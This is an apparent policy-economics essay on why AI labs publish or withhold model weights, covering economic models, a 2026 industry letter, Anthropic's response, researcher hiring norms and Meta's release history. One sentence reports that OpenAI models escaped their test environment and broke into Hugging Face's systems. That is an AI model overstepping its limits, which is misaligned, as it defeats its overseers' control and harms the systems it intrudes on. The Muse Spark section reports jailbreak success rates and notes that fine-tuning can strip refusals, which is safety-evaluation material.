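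According to Jamison and Yu, Habibi (2025) finds that firms have less incentive to release a model the closer it is to the frontier. Habibi also predicts that medium-sized firms are the most likely to publish, where a firm's size is its share of the products that could use the model. Presumably, a firm with few of these products gains little from faster progress, while a firm with most of them has less need for outsiders' ideas.

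Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add the passage of time. In the first period, a lab sells access to its model to a company that builds an application on it. The lab chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be. In the second period, a cheaper rival appears, and the company can switch. Openness makes the application cheaper to build at first, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. Meanwhile, the company gains experience with the first model, which makes staying cheaper. It stays if

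k × Q ≥ η,

where Q is the work it has put into the application, η is the first lab's openness, and k is how much its experience reduces later costs.

The lab's best policy depends on how much experience matters (k). If it matters little, the lab cannot keep the customer at a reasonable cost, so it opens fully, charges the high fee while it can, and lets the customer go. If experience matters more, the lab restricts openness to keep the customer. If it matters a great deal, the lab charges less and opens up again, though not fully, because the customer will stay anyway. A firm that cares only about profit may therefore become less open and then more open as customers grow more attached to its model. The result assumes a single customer and two models of roughly equal ability, and "openness" includes documentation and tools as well as weights.

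Jamison and Yu fitted a model to data on 95 open-weight models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI published between 2023 and 2025. Openness increased adoption of weaker models, but this benefit shrank as quality rose and disappeared at a score of about 0.43 on their quality scale. The median score was 0.17 and the maximum was 0.58. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, and only Alibaba showed a clear short-term return. They conclude that firms publish mainly for long-term gains, such as better future models and a larger market.

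That conclusion depends on assuming that the firms were maximising profit. Jamison and Yu inferred the cost of openness by choosing figures that would make the firms' actual decisions as close to profitable as possible, and attributed what short-term revenue could not explain to expected future gains. If Meta had published Llama partly because its researchers believed in openness, the same calculation would have counted their belief as expected future gains. The data also contain no closed models, so they cannot show what distinguishes firms that publish from firms that don't.

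The other models have a similar limitation. They show that publishing can be profitable under certain conditions, so a firm could have reason to publish without being idealistic. But profit-seeking is a premise of these models, so they cannot establish that profit was the reason for publishing.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

Companies' positions on other people's models provide a different kind of evidence. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter began with 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The list later grew to about 270,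 most of which are in a few lines of business.

| What they sell | Examples | What they gain from free models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell, Lenovo | More buyers of hardware |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, DigitalOcean | More customers renting computers |
| Hosting for open models | Hugging Face, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | A supply of models to host |
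| Software that uses AI | SAP, ServiceNow, Notion, Replit | Lower costs and less dependence on one lab |
| Advertising | Meta, Pinterest | Cheaper tools for users and advertisers |
| Investment in startups | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the companies they own shares in |
| Services around their own open models | Mistral, Arcee AI | Freedom to keep publishing |
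| Access to closed models | OpenAI, Google | Little, and possibly lower prices for their main models |
| Nothing, or very little | EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation | No obvious profit |

Most signatories buy models or sell complements to them, as the strategic explanation predicts. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* also concluded that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Its members' belief in openness better explains EleutherAI's position.

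The letter is weaker evidence about release itself. Signing required almost nothing of the signatories, none of whom promised to publish a model. Nvidia sells more chips whether the free models come from Nvidia, Meta or Moonshot, so it can favour open weights and leave most of the expense to others. Lerner and Tirole expected this free-rider problem to keep companies' subsidies for open source small unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched an alliance with more than 25 companies, but its purpose was to promote open research and favourable regulation, which is much cheaper than training a frontier model.

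OpenAI and Google are the difficult cases. Google also sells cloud services and advertising, so it has something to gain. OpenAI depends much more on selling access, and two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI shared Anthropic's concerns. Yet OpenAI signed within days. Its executives may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with developers and the White House, or they may have agreed with the letter, having already published gpt-oss.

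The signatories say that defenders against cyberattacks need strong models they can run themselves, and they may be right even if the argument suits them. That same month, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open ones.

### Anthropic and the interests of closed labs

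Anthropic, which did not sign, earns its money by selling access to its models and has no large chip, cloud or advertising business, so under the inequality it has almost nothing to gain from publishing weights and a great deal to lose. It was worth $965 billion in May 2026 and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused the company of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already warned of regulatory capture, in which large firms use safety rules to keep out smaller competitors.

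On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop hostile governments or criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubted that they help defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes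 years.

Amodei's opposition to a ban is some evidence against a commercial motive, because a ban would have removed cheap competitors. But the measures he supports would also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese labs that publish the strongest open-weight models. Mandatory testing would apply to everyone, but open-weight developers would probably find it harder to pass, since evaluators have to consider what an attacker could do by altering the weights. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly concluded that the cybersecurity concerns are credible but that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

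Amodei's stated reasons may still be sincere. Open-weight release does remove a developer's means of controlling a model, regardless of who makes the argument. Anthropic has also accepted commercial losses over other principles. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's treatment of its weaker models is better evidence of its motives than its statements are. At its launch, Kimi K3 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability. Once Kimi K3's weights were public, publishing Opus 4.8's weights would have added little danger by that measure, yet Anthropic keeps its models' weights private. This suggests a commercial motive alongside the safety one. It isn't conclusive, because a general index may miss differences in dangerous skills, and the weights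 might reveal methods that Anthropic uses in its stronger models.

### Can the strategic explanation be wrong?

The main objection to the strategic explanation is that it can be made to fit any decision afterwards. OpenAI's decision to sign the letter looks like a closed lab protecting its reputation, but a refusal would have looked like a closed lab protecting its sales.

Small labs raise the same problem. Lerner and Tirole's reasoning suggests that a small company should publish because it has little to lose. But a developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that startups rarely publish their models because "the model itself is all they have", whereas big companies have other services to sell. Both arguments are sensible, but someone who chooses between them after seeing what a lab did can explain either decision. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with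 their own model, which is that differences in ability, complementary products or marketing could all produce the patterns it describes.

Testing this explanation fairly would require estimating the costs and gains of release before the decision. Much of the information is public or can be estimated: how much of the firm's revenue comes from selling access to models, how far it is behind the best competitor, how large its complementary businesses are, and whether a similar model is already free. For a small lab, the important question is whether it has paying customers to lose. Long-term benefits should count only if executives described them at the time, preferably in private.

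The firm-strategy explanation would be in doubt if a market leader that depends on model sales and has no large complementary business released the weights of its best model while customers were still paying for it. No lab in that position had done so by December 2026. This is evidence against the idea that a norm of openness determines what market leaders do, though researchers worried about misuse may also have wanted the weights withheld.

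The strategy explanation would face nearly as serious a problem if a follower caught up, gained many paying customers, and kept publishing its best models for several generations. Kimi K3 comes fairly close. Moonshot released its weights even though it ranked third on the general index and was expensive at $15 per million output tokens. But Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, so releasing the weights may have lost it fewer sales than the model's ranking suggests. Meta is a better test because it could afford all the chips it needed. It published Llama's weights but withheld those of its 2026 model, Muse Spark.

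The strategy explanation would also be weaker if a lab changed its release policy after new research leaders arrived, while its revenue, rivals and complements stayed the same. Executives could still claim a commercial reason, but someone who had estimated the costs and gains beforehand would have expected no change.

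## The case that norms work through hiring

Executives may follow a norm of openness they do not share because they need to hire researchers who do. Few researchers know how to train a leading AI model, so those who do can choose between employers. If they prefer to work openly, a lab that lets them can hire better people or pay them less. On this view, a firm follows the norm for strategic reasons and will stop once researchers cannot find a more open employer, or once they will accept higher pay or a kind of openness that costs the firm less.

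### Whether scientists accept lower pay to publish

The economist Scott Stern tested the underlying idea on biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He compared the job offers that each person received. Comparing the salaries of different scientists would have been misleading, because the most able tend to get both the highest pay and the most freedom to publish. Biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post often get several offers at once, and his sample covered 66 of them with 164 offers. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research.

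Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides, writes Stern's reasoning as

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ – αₛ)S.

Here w is the salary, and S is 1 if the employer lets its researchers take part in open science and 0 if it does not. The researcher's ability is γ, and each unit of ability is worth β₀ to any employer. Taking part in open science may also make researchers more productive. That gain is βₛ, and the researcher receives a share φ of it. The value the researcher places on openness is αₛ. Suppose openness makes someone $20,000 a year more productive, they receive half of that, and they value openness at $30,000. The open employer can then pay them $20,000 less than a secretive one.

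Stern found that more science-oriented employers offered the same person lower salaries. The result held when he left out academic jobs, which differ from company jobs in many ways. It disappeared when he compared offers made to different people, as one would expect if abler scientists get both higher salaries and more science-oriented jobs. The sample was small, though, and employers that allow publishing may have other attractions, such as more interesting projects.

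Later surveys found that scientists vary widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need for industrial research jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. Some seemed to see publishing as a burden. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, extended the question to more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay.

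A secretive company could therefore hire people who do not mind secrecy. But more able scientists want more pay to give up publishing. They also expect high pay everywhere, so *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011) concluded that these scientists are no cheaper than others for a company that allows publishing, but more expensive for one that restricts it. If leading AI researchers are similar, the effect of openness should appear as extra pay at closed labs rather than low salaries at open ones.

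Candidates who cared more about money asked for less extra pay to give up publishing, while those who wanted recognition from peers or hoped to contribute to society asked for more. Someone who publishes mainly to get a better job later may accept other proof of ability, such as a few years at a famous closed lab, but someone who thinks discoveries belong to everybody probably would not. All these studies are about publishing papers, not releasing weights, and they mostly cover biologists.

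### What research leaders and executives said

Private emails from OpenAI's first weeks are good evidence that hiring influenced its openness. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led the rival lab DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that open-sourcing AI might be very dangerous, and linked to an essay on the subject. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the essay in an email to Musk and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Until then, he thought sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", copying in two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. The exchange later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

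When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a public reply to Musk, it stopped before the words about recruitment, though they appeared in the copies of the emails it released, as VentureBeat reported. Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That goes a little further than the email. Sutskever mentioned recruitment in a parenthesis and did not call it the only reason. But he was writing privately to Musk, who was funding the lab, and he already expected the policy to change. He was also a leading researcher, so he presumably knew what other researchers wanted.

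Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, FAIR, made the same argument in public. According to Shead's *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds*, LeCun attracted researchers by offering them open research, and FAIR required them to publish. LeCun said that forbidding scientists to discuss their work would "basically ruin their career". He was still saying so in 2020, when FAIR published almost all its research and most of its code, according to The Next Web (2020).

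These statements are about research in general. Mark Zuckerberg applied the argument to model weights in early 2024, when he told investors why Meta gave Llama away. He said that openness "helps us recruit the best people at Meta", according to the extract in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Meta Open-Sources Its AI*. He listed this third, after improvements by outside developers and the chance to set an industry standard. An interviewee at BAAI, a Chinese research institute, told Linåker and colleagues that openness helps recruitment, and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has linked openness to talent.

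Apple went further and changed its policy. It had banned its AI researchers from publishing for years, and academics said this made it harder to recruit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said in 2015 that really strong people did not want to work where everything was secret, according to 9to5Mac (2015). In October 2016 Apple hired Russ Salakhutdinov from Carnegie Mellon University as its director of AI research, and in December he announced at a large conference that Apple would start publishing. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that the aim was to attract and keep talented researchers.

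This is close to a case in which the staff changed but the market position did not, and the policy moved towards the new hire's views. But Apple may have decided to publish before it hired Salakhutdinov, perhaps in order to hire him. The concession was also modest. Apple's first paper appeared that month and was about using computer-generated pictures to train image recognition, but *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) notes that the company had not explained how it would choose what to keep secret.

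### Adding hiring to the release inequality

Hiring adds a term to the left side of the inequality for a profit-seeking firm, which now releases a model if

complement profit + adoption value + hiring value > lost model revenue + help to rivals.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab employs 300 researchers at $1 million a year each, and that each would accept 15% less to work openly. Openness is then worth

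300 × $1m × 0.15 = $45m a year.

A lab that would otherwise lose $30 million a year by publishing its weights gains $15 million instead. The market leader in the earlier example was $4.7 billion short. To cover that in one year, each of its 300 researchers would have to give up about $15.7 million for openness, many times their salary.

The $45 million is calculated as if all staff minded secrecy equally. If a third of them would work in secret without extra pay, the hiring value falls to $30 million and the lab only breaks even. Sauermann and Roach found that slightly more than a third of PhD candidates heading for industry would accept secrecy on those terms.

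But savings on salaries may understate the benefit of openness, because some researchers would refuse any offer from a closed lab. If openness brought in ten such researchers, each worth $10 million a year more to the lab than the person it would otherwise have hired, the hiring value would rise by $100 million a year. That would persuade more followers to publish but would still make little difference to the leader.

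The hiring value of publishing weights also depends on what other labs do. A lab would gain no recruiting advantage from publishing if every other lab did the same. If all labs kept their weights private, researchers who wanted openness could only move to a university, start a company or put up with the secrecy.

### Closed labs that hire from the same pool

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have still had little trouble hiring, which suggests that leading researchers don't insist on open weights. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 of them for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7, and Meta, known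 for its open-weight Llama models, hired three.

These ratios are a rough measure of a lab's appeal, because a young, fast-growing company has few long-serving employees to lose, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might soon be worth a lot. Still, a lab evidently does not have to publish its best weights to hire good researchers.

Google DeepMind is a more informative case because it became more secretive about research it had previously been willing to share. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report that cited seven current and former scientists and said the lab had made publishing harder. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*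 adds that the lab blocked papers containing sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer". Another, in the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the lab now publishing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers made public in a 2017 paper. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

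Google's managers presumably knew that researchers would dislike the rules, and accepted this to keep useful ideas from competitors. It is less clear whether the rules hurt recruitment. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in its home region (Europe, the Middle East and Africa), but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the new rules. But both comparisons start about two years before the Financial Times report, so part of the decline may predate the rules.

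DeepMind's staff mostly gave other reasons for the departures. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees cited well-funded rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some described burnout, and one safety researcher resigned over a contract with the Pentagon. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products for Google, but that is more about what they worked on than about publishing it.

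Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People who wanted above all to publish weights would be unlikely to choose Anthropic or OpenAI. Those who joined these two labs may have hoped for more freedom to publish papers, but they seem more likely to have wanted the shares, the work or a lab that was doing well.

The specialties of the people who joined and left DeepMind fit the hiring explanation better. The lab's embargo applied to generative AI, and specialists in roughly that area, language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound), made up 19.2% of the leavers but only 15.6% of the joiners. Specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science made up a larger share of the joiners than of the leavers. But rivals probably also offered the most money to people who could build language models,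 so pay could have produced the same pattern.

### Whether money has replaced openness

By 2026, according to Nolan, AI labs were offering leading researchers salaries more typical of professional athletes, along with shares that could make early employees billionaires. DeepMind tried to keep some of its staff with large bonuses and extra shares.

High pay at closed labs is consistent with researchers still caring about openness, since Stern's reasoning implies that secretive employers will have to pay more. But Meta also made very large offers despite its reputation for openness, which suggests that labs were mostly bidding for scarce skills and that any compensation for secrecy was a small part of the pay.

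How much openness matters in such a market depends on whether its value to researchers rises with their pay. If someone earning $1 million would give up a fixed $150,000 to work openly, a closed lab that offers $10 million can easily outbid an open one. If they would give up 15% at any salary, openness is worth $1.5 million a year to someone earning $10 million, and $450 million a year to a lab with 300 such researchers. Researchers who are already rich might give up an even larger share, since they need the money less. Sauermann and Roach found that people who care more about money would give up less pay to publish, but their respondents were PhD candidates who had never faced offers this large.

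If norms work through hiring, the intense competition for researchers in 2025 and 2026 should have made labs more open. Yet DeepMind tightened its rules and Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark. Executives apparently judged that paying researchers to accept secrecy would cost less than being more open.

### Papers instead of weights

Most of the evidence that openness attracts researchers is about papers. LeCun argued that scientists build their careers on intellectual impact, which a paper can provide without the weights. Apple hoped to improve its recruiting by letting researchers publish papers, not weights. DeepMind had announced its language model Gopher without publishing the weights, yet the company still made almost half the hires that Zeki counted in its home region in 2022–23.

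Publishing papers usually helps a lab's competitors less than releasing weights does, because a competitor who reads a paper still has to pay for training. An executive who wants openness only for recruitment would therefore allow papers first, then perhaps code and small models, and release the best model's weights last. For hiring, releasing weights is worth only what it adds to the appeal of papers, which could be much less than $45 million. DeepMind's embargo suggests that papers also hurt a lab's competitive position when they contain methods that rivals can use.

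Publishing papers may not be enough for researchers who hold the free-software ethic. Zuckerberg had such people in mind when he said that developers and researchers "want to work on open systems that will be widely adopted". Osborne reviews earlier research which found that a good reputation among open-source developers helps companies hire programmers. But a lab might earn that reputation by releasing its tools and smaller models while keeping its best model closed.

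### Data that would settle the question

Economists could repeat Stern's study with AI researchers. They would need all the offers each person received, including bonuses and shares, and each lab's rules at the time for papers, code and weights. They would also need to know how much computing power each lab promised, because researchers want it and the richest labs have the most. If a researcher turned down a higher offer from a lab that publishes only papers to join one that publishes weights, the difference would be a fair estimate of what open weights are worth to that person.

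Companies rarely disclose their job offers, but job moves are easier to observe. A study could track moves before and after a lab changes its rules, and compare the staff affected with colleagues who were not. At DeepMind, it might compare researchers who work on language models with those who work on robots, after allowing for the pay that rivals offered each group. Monthly figures from before and after the change would be much more useful than figures from only the start and end of a three-year decline.

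It would also help to ask people what they value before they choose a job, since afterwards they may adjust their reasons to fit the choice. Roach and Sauermann (2022) followed 2,394 science and engineering PhDs from graduate school into industry to study how ability and preferences affect whether people join startups. Boudou (2025) used confidential records that link 40 cohorts of American PhDs to their pay and publications. Adding employers' release policies to data like these could show whether researchers who value openness move when a lab stops releasing model weights, and how much pay they give up.

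Such data would show what researchers want, but not whether executives respond. Testing that would require labs' dated records of which candidates turned them down and why. If the hiring explanation is right, a lab that keeps losing candidates to more open competitors should later publish more, even if its revenue and rivals stay the same.

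## Does release follow a firm's market position? Meta from 2023 to 2026

Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since he founded it as Facebook in 2004, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes. The company first shared its LLaMA language model only with researchers, then gave its best models to almost anyone, and then kept its best model closed. In October 2026 it published a strong model while selling access to stronger ones. Zuckerberg had the final say throughout, so the causes of these changes must lie in Meta's business, its staff, the models or his own views.

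### LLaMA and the habits of a research lab

FAIR, Meta's research lab, was giving away AI work well before language models were worth much money. Meta's original Frontier AI Framework, a safety policy, states that FAIR and the product teams had been open-sourcing research and models for over a decade. In 2022 FAIR offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B and published the logbook where its engineers noted crashes and restarts during training. Other scientists could learn a lot from the logbook, but publishing it had no obvious benefit for Meta's market position.

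FAIR's researchers also built the first LLaMA, which Zuckerberg announced on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta said it wanted to help researchers who lacked large computers. It sent the weights only to applicants it approved, under a licence that banned commercial use. ChatGPT had been out for three months, and Meta had no comparable product to sell.

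About a week later, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan after one recipient leaked the weights. Meta's staff had planned to widen access slowly, if at all, but by the time the company asked websites to remove copies, anyone who wanted the weights could find them. Programmers soon got the smaller versions running on laptops, and a group at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest one into a chatbot for less than $600.

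Among Meta's releases, LLaMA is the best evidence for the norm explanation. Its licence banned commercial use, so Meta gave up most of the adoption that a strategist would want from a release. Meta could still hope for useful research, goodwill and easier recruiting. A lab without FAIR's habits might well have published a paper and kept the weights private, as DeepMind had done with Gopher. Still, Meta risked very little by sharing LLaMA, since it had no paying customers to lose. That may be why executives agreed to a release that FAIR's culture may have led someone to propose.

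The leak makes it harder to attribute Meta's releases to either norms or strategy, because no one at Meta decided to circulate LLaMA so widely. Meta's executives did see from it how much outside developers would do with a free model. If that persuaded them to publish the next one openly, Meta began releasing weights because of researchers' norms and continued for its executives' own reasons.

Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who worked on LLaMA at Meta, left in 2023 to help found Mistral, which published the weights of its first model that September. They may have kept FAIR's habit of releasing research openly, but an unknown startup also had good reason to seek attention.

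### Llama 2 and Llama 3: free for nearly everyone except rivals

Within days of announcing LLaMA, Zuckerberg set up a product group for generative AI. That group, rather than FAIR, released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with Microsoft as its main partner. Companies could now use the model commercially. At the time, OpenAI led the field with GPT-4, and Meta still had little of its own to sell.

Llama 2's licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which affected only a few giants such as Google. It also barred everyone from using the model's output to improve a competing language model. A company that wants its model adopted without helping its rivals has a reason to exclude competitors, which a believer in scientific sharing does not. Meta relaxed the rule about outputs a year later, in the licence for Llama 3.1.

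Safety had some influence too. Meta published a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights but held back one with 34 billion because it had not had time to test it properly. Incomplete testing could therefore delay a release even in Meta's most open period, though only for a model that few people would miss.

Meta also became less open about data. In the LLaMA paper, FAIR had listed the training datasets, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. In the Llama 2 paper, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available online data. Eleven days before Llama 2 came out, writers including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman had sued Meta for copyright infringement, relying on the list in the LLaMA paper. Meta's lawyers therefore had good reason to object to another list, whatever the researchers wanted.

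That lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, is the main source of internal documents about Llama. In messages that became public in 2025, staff discussed training on LibGen, a library of pirated books. According to one memo, Meta approved its use for Llama 3 after someone took the question to "MZ", presumably Zuckerberg. Managers also wrote about catching up with GPT-4 and dismissed Mistral as a minor competitor. These documents mostly concern training data, so they reveal little about how executives debated releasing weights. They show that managers were thinking about competition, as one would expect at any company.

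Two other disclosures in the case are more relevant. According to a court filing, Meta received a share of the revenue that some hosting companies earned from Llama. Meta had also forecast that its generative AI products would bring in $2–3 billion in 2025 and at least $460 billion by 2035. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2023 that large cloud companies reselling Llama ought to pay, so the revenue share was not really a secret. But Meta's executives evidently expected generative AI to bring in revenue even while they were giving the weights away.

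Zuckerberg gave his fullest argument for openness in a letter published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and said he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. He expected outside developers to make Llama better and cheaper to run, as had happened when Meta shared its data-centre designs. He also argued that open models would be safer and would spread power more widely. At a conference a few days later, he said that Meta was releasing its models because a large ecosystem would improve its own products, not out of altruism.

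That remark deserves some trust because claiming a generous motive would have made him look better. It also fits Meta's business at the time, which was selling advertising. However, he had already said in an April 2024 interview that Meta had not promised to release everything, and would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that publishing it would be irresponsible.

### 2025: a failed model and new leaders

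Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but held back the largest, Behemoth. Fortune (2025) reported that Llama 4 was widely seen as a flop, with complaints about a rushed release and possibly inflated test results. It also reported that Meta seemed to be falling behind DeepSeek even among open models. Meta had also been losing senior researchers and engineers for a year.

Zuckerberg responded by replacing much of the AI leadership. Meta paid $14.3 billion in a deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. A separate Fortune (2025) article describes a memo in which Zuckerberg named 11 leading researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some reportedly after very large pay offers. They joined a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July the *New York Times* reported that the group's leaders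 had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Yann LeCun, the most prominent defender of openness at FAIR, announced in November that he was leaving.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share the benefits of AI as broadly as possible, but wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

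Zuckerberg became more cautious about releasing weights after Llama 4 failed. A simple version of the strategic explanation, in which followers publish and leaders don't, predicts the opposite, because Meta had less to lose than before. A better version considers what executives expected to have, since nobody can take back published weights. Zuckerberg was about to spend enormous sums in the hope of catching up, and executives who take such a risk want to be able to charge for the result. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a later podcast interview, he recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025 before he had seen the new models. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

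The staff explanation fits the letter equally well. Many of the new researchers came from labs that kept their best weights private, so they were used to closed models, and those who cared most about openness were leaving. A safety explanation is also possible, but only for future models, because in July 2025 Meta's models were weaker than ones DeepSeek had already published.

### Muse Spark and the first closed flagship

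Meta Superintelligence Labs introduced its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and did not publish the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta used Muse Spark in its own assistant, Meta AI, but did not yet sell general access to developers.

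Before the launch, reports suggested that Meta planned to publish open versions of its new models eventually. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* gives two reasons for starting with closed ones: managing safety risks and protecting the models' specifications, which is a commercial reason. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

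Some evidence supported the safety reason. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes testing the model for risks involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. The model did well enough on the chemistry and biology tests that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to a catastrophe, so it rated the model "high risk" before safeguards. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding systems to detect persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns over time.

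Meta would lose most of those safeguards if it published the weights, because it could not monitor outside users or stop them from removing the refusals by fine-tuning. Meta's evaluators did not test malicious fine-tuning because they assumed users would not have the weights. Even with the refusals in place, automated attackers that adapted over several messages got the model to break its content rules in 44.6% of attempts on one test, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta therefore had no sound basis in April for publishing Muse Spark's weights, whatever its commercial plans.

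Meta did introduce the closed model in stages. After preliminary tests, it gave early versions to a small percentage of its users, with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on, before releasing the model to everyone. A company can do this for purely practical reasons, since software companies routinely test new features on a few users.

### The return to open weights

Meta's policy changed again within four months. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that developers could run on a laptop, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

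The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that no single AI can be good for everybody because people want different things. Safety therefore depends on spreading AI widely enough for people and institutions to keep one another in check. In his example, trials would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. He called open source a way of preventing centralisation. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world, and asked for looser rules on training data and distillation to help achieve this. Looser rules would help Meta, as would goodwill from officials worried about China.

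The legal analogy is weakest where attack is easier than defence. Two parties with equally good lawyers can fight to a draw, but a person who releases a dangerous virus does not have to defeat anybody. Zuckerberg acknowledged that there is little precedent for judging biological risk. He proposed controlling the physical materials and developing cures faster, and said Meta would adjust if harmful examples began to appear. Adjusting would be difficult if an example involved weights Meta had already published.

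By the time Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark 1.2, it had two newer generations.

| Model | When in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed at first |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | 15 October | Open, with Meta's own licence |

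When Meta launched version 1.3, it said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). It called the two Wonder models its most capable and offered access through its API (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). At launch, it had not said whether it would publish their weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

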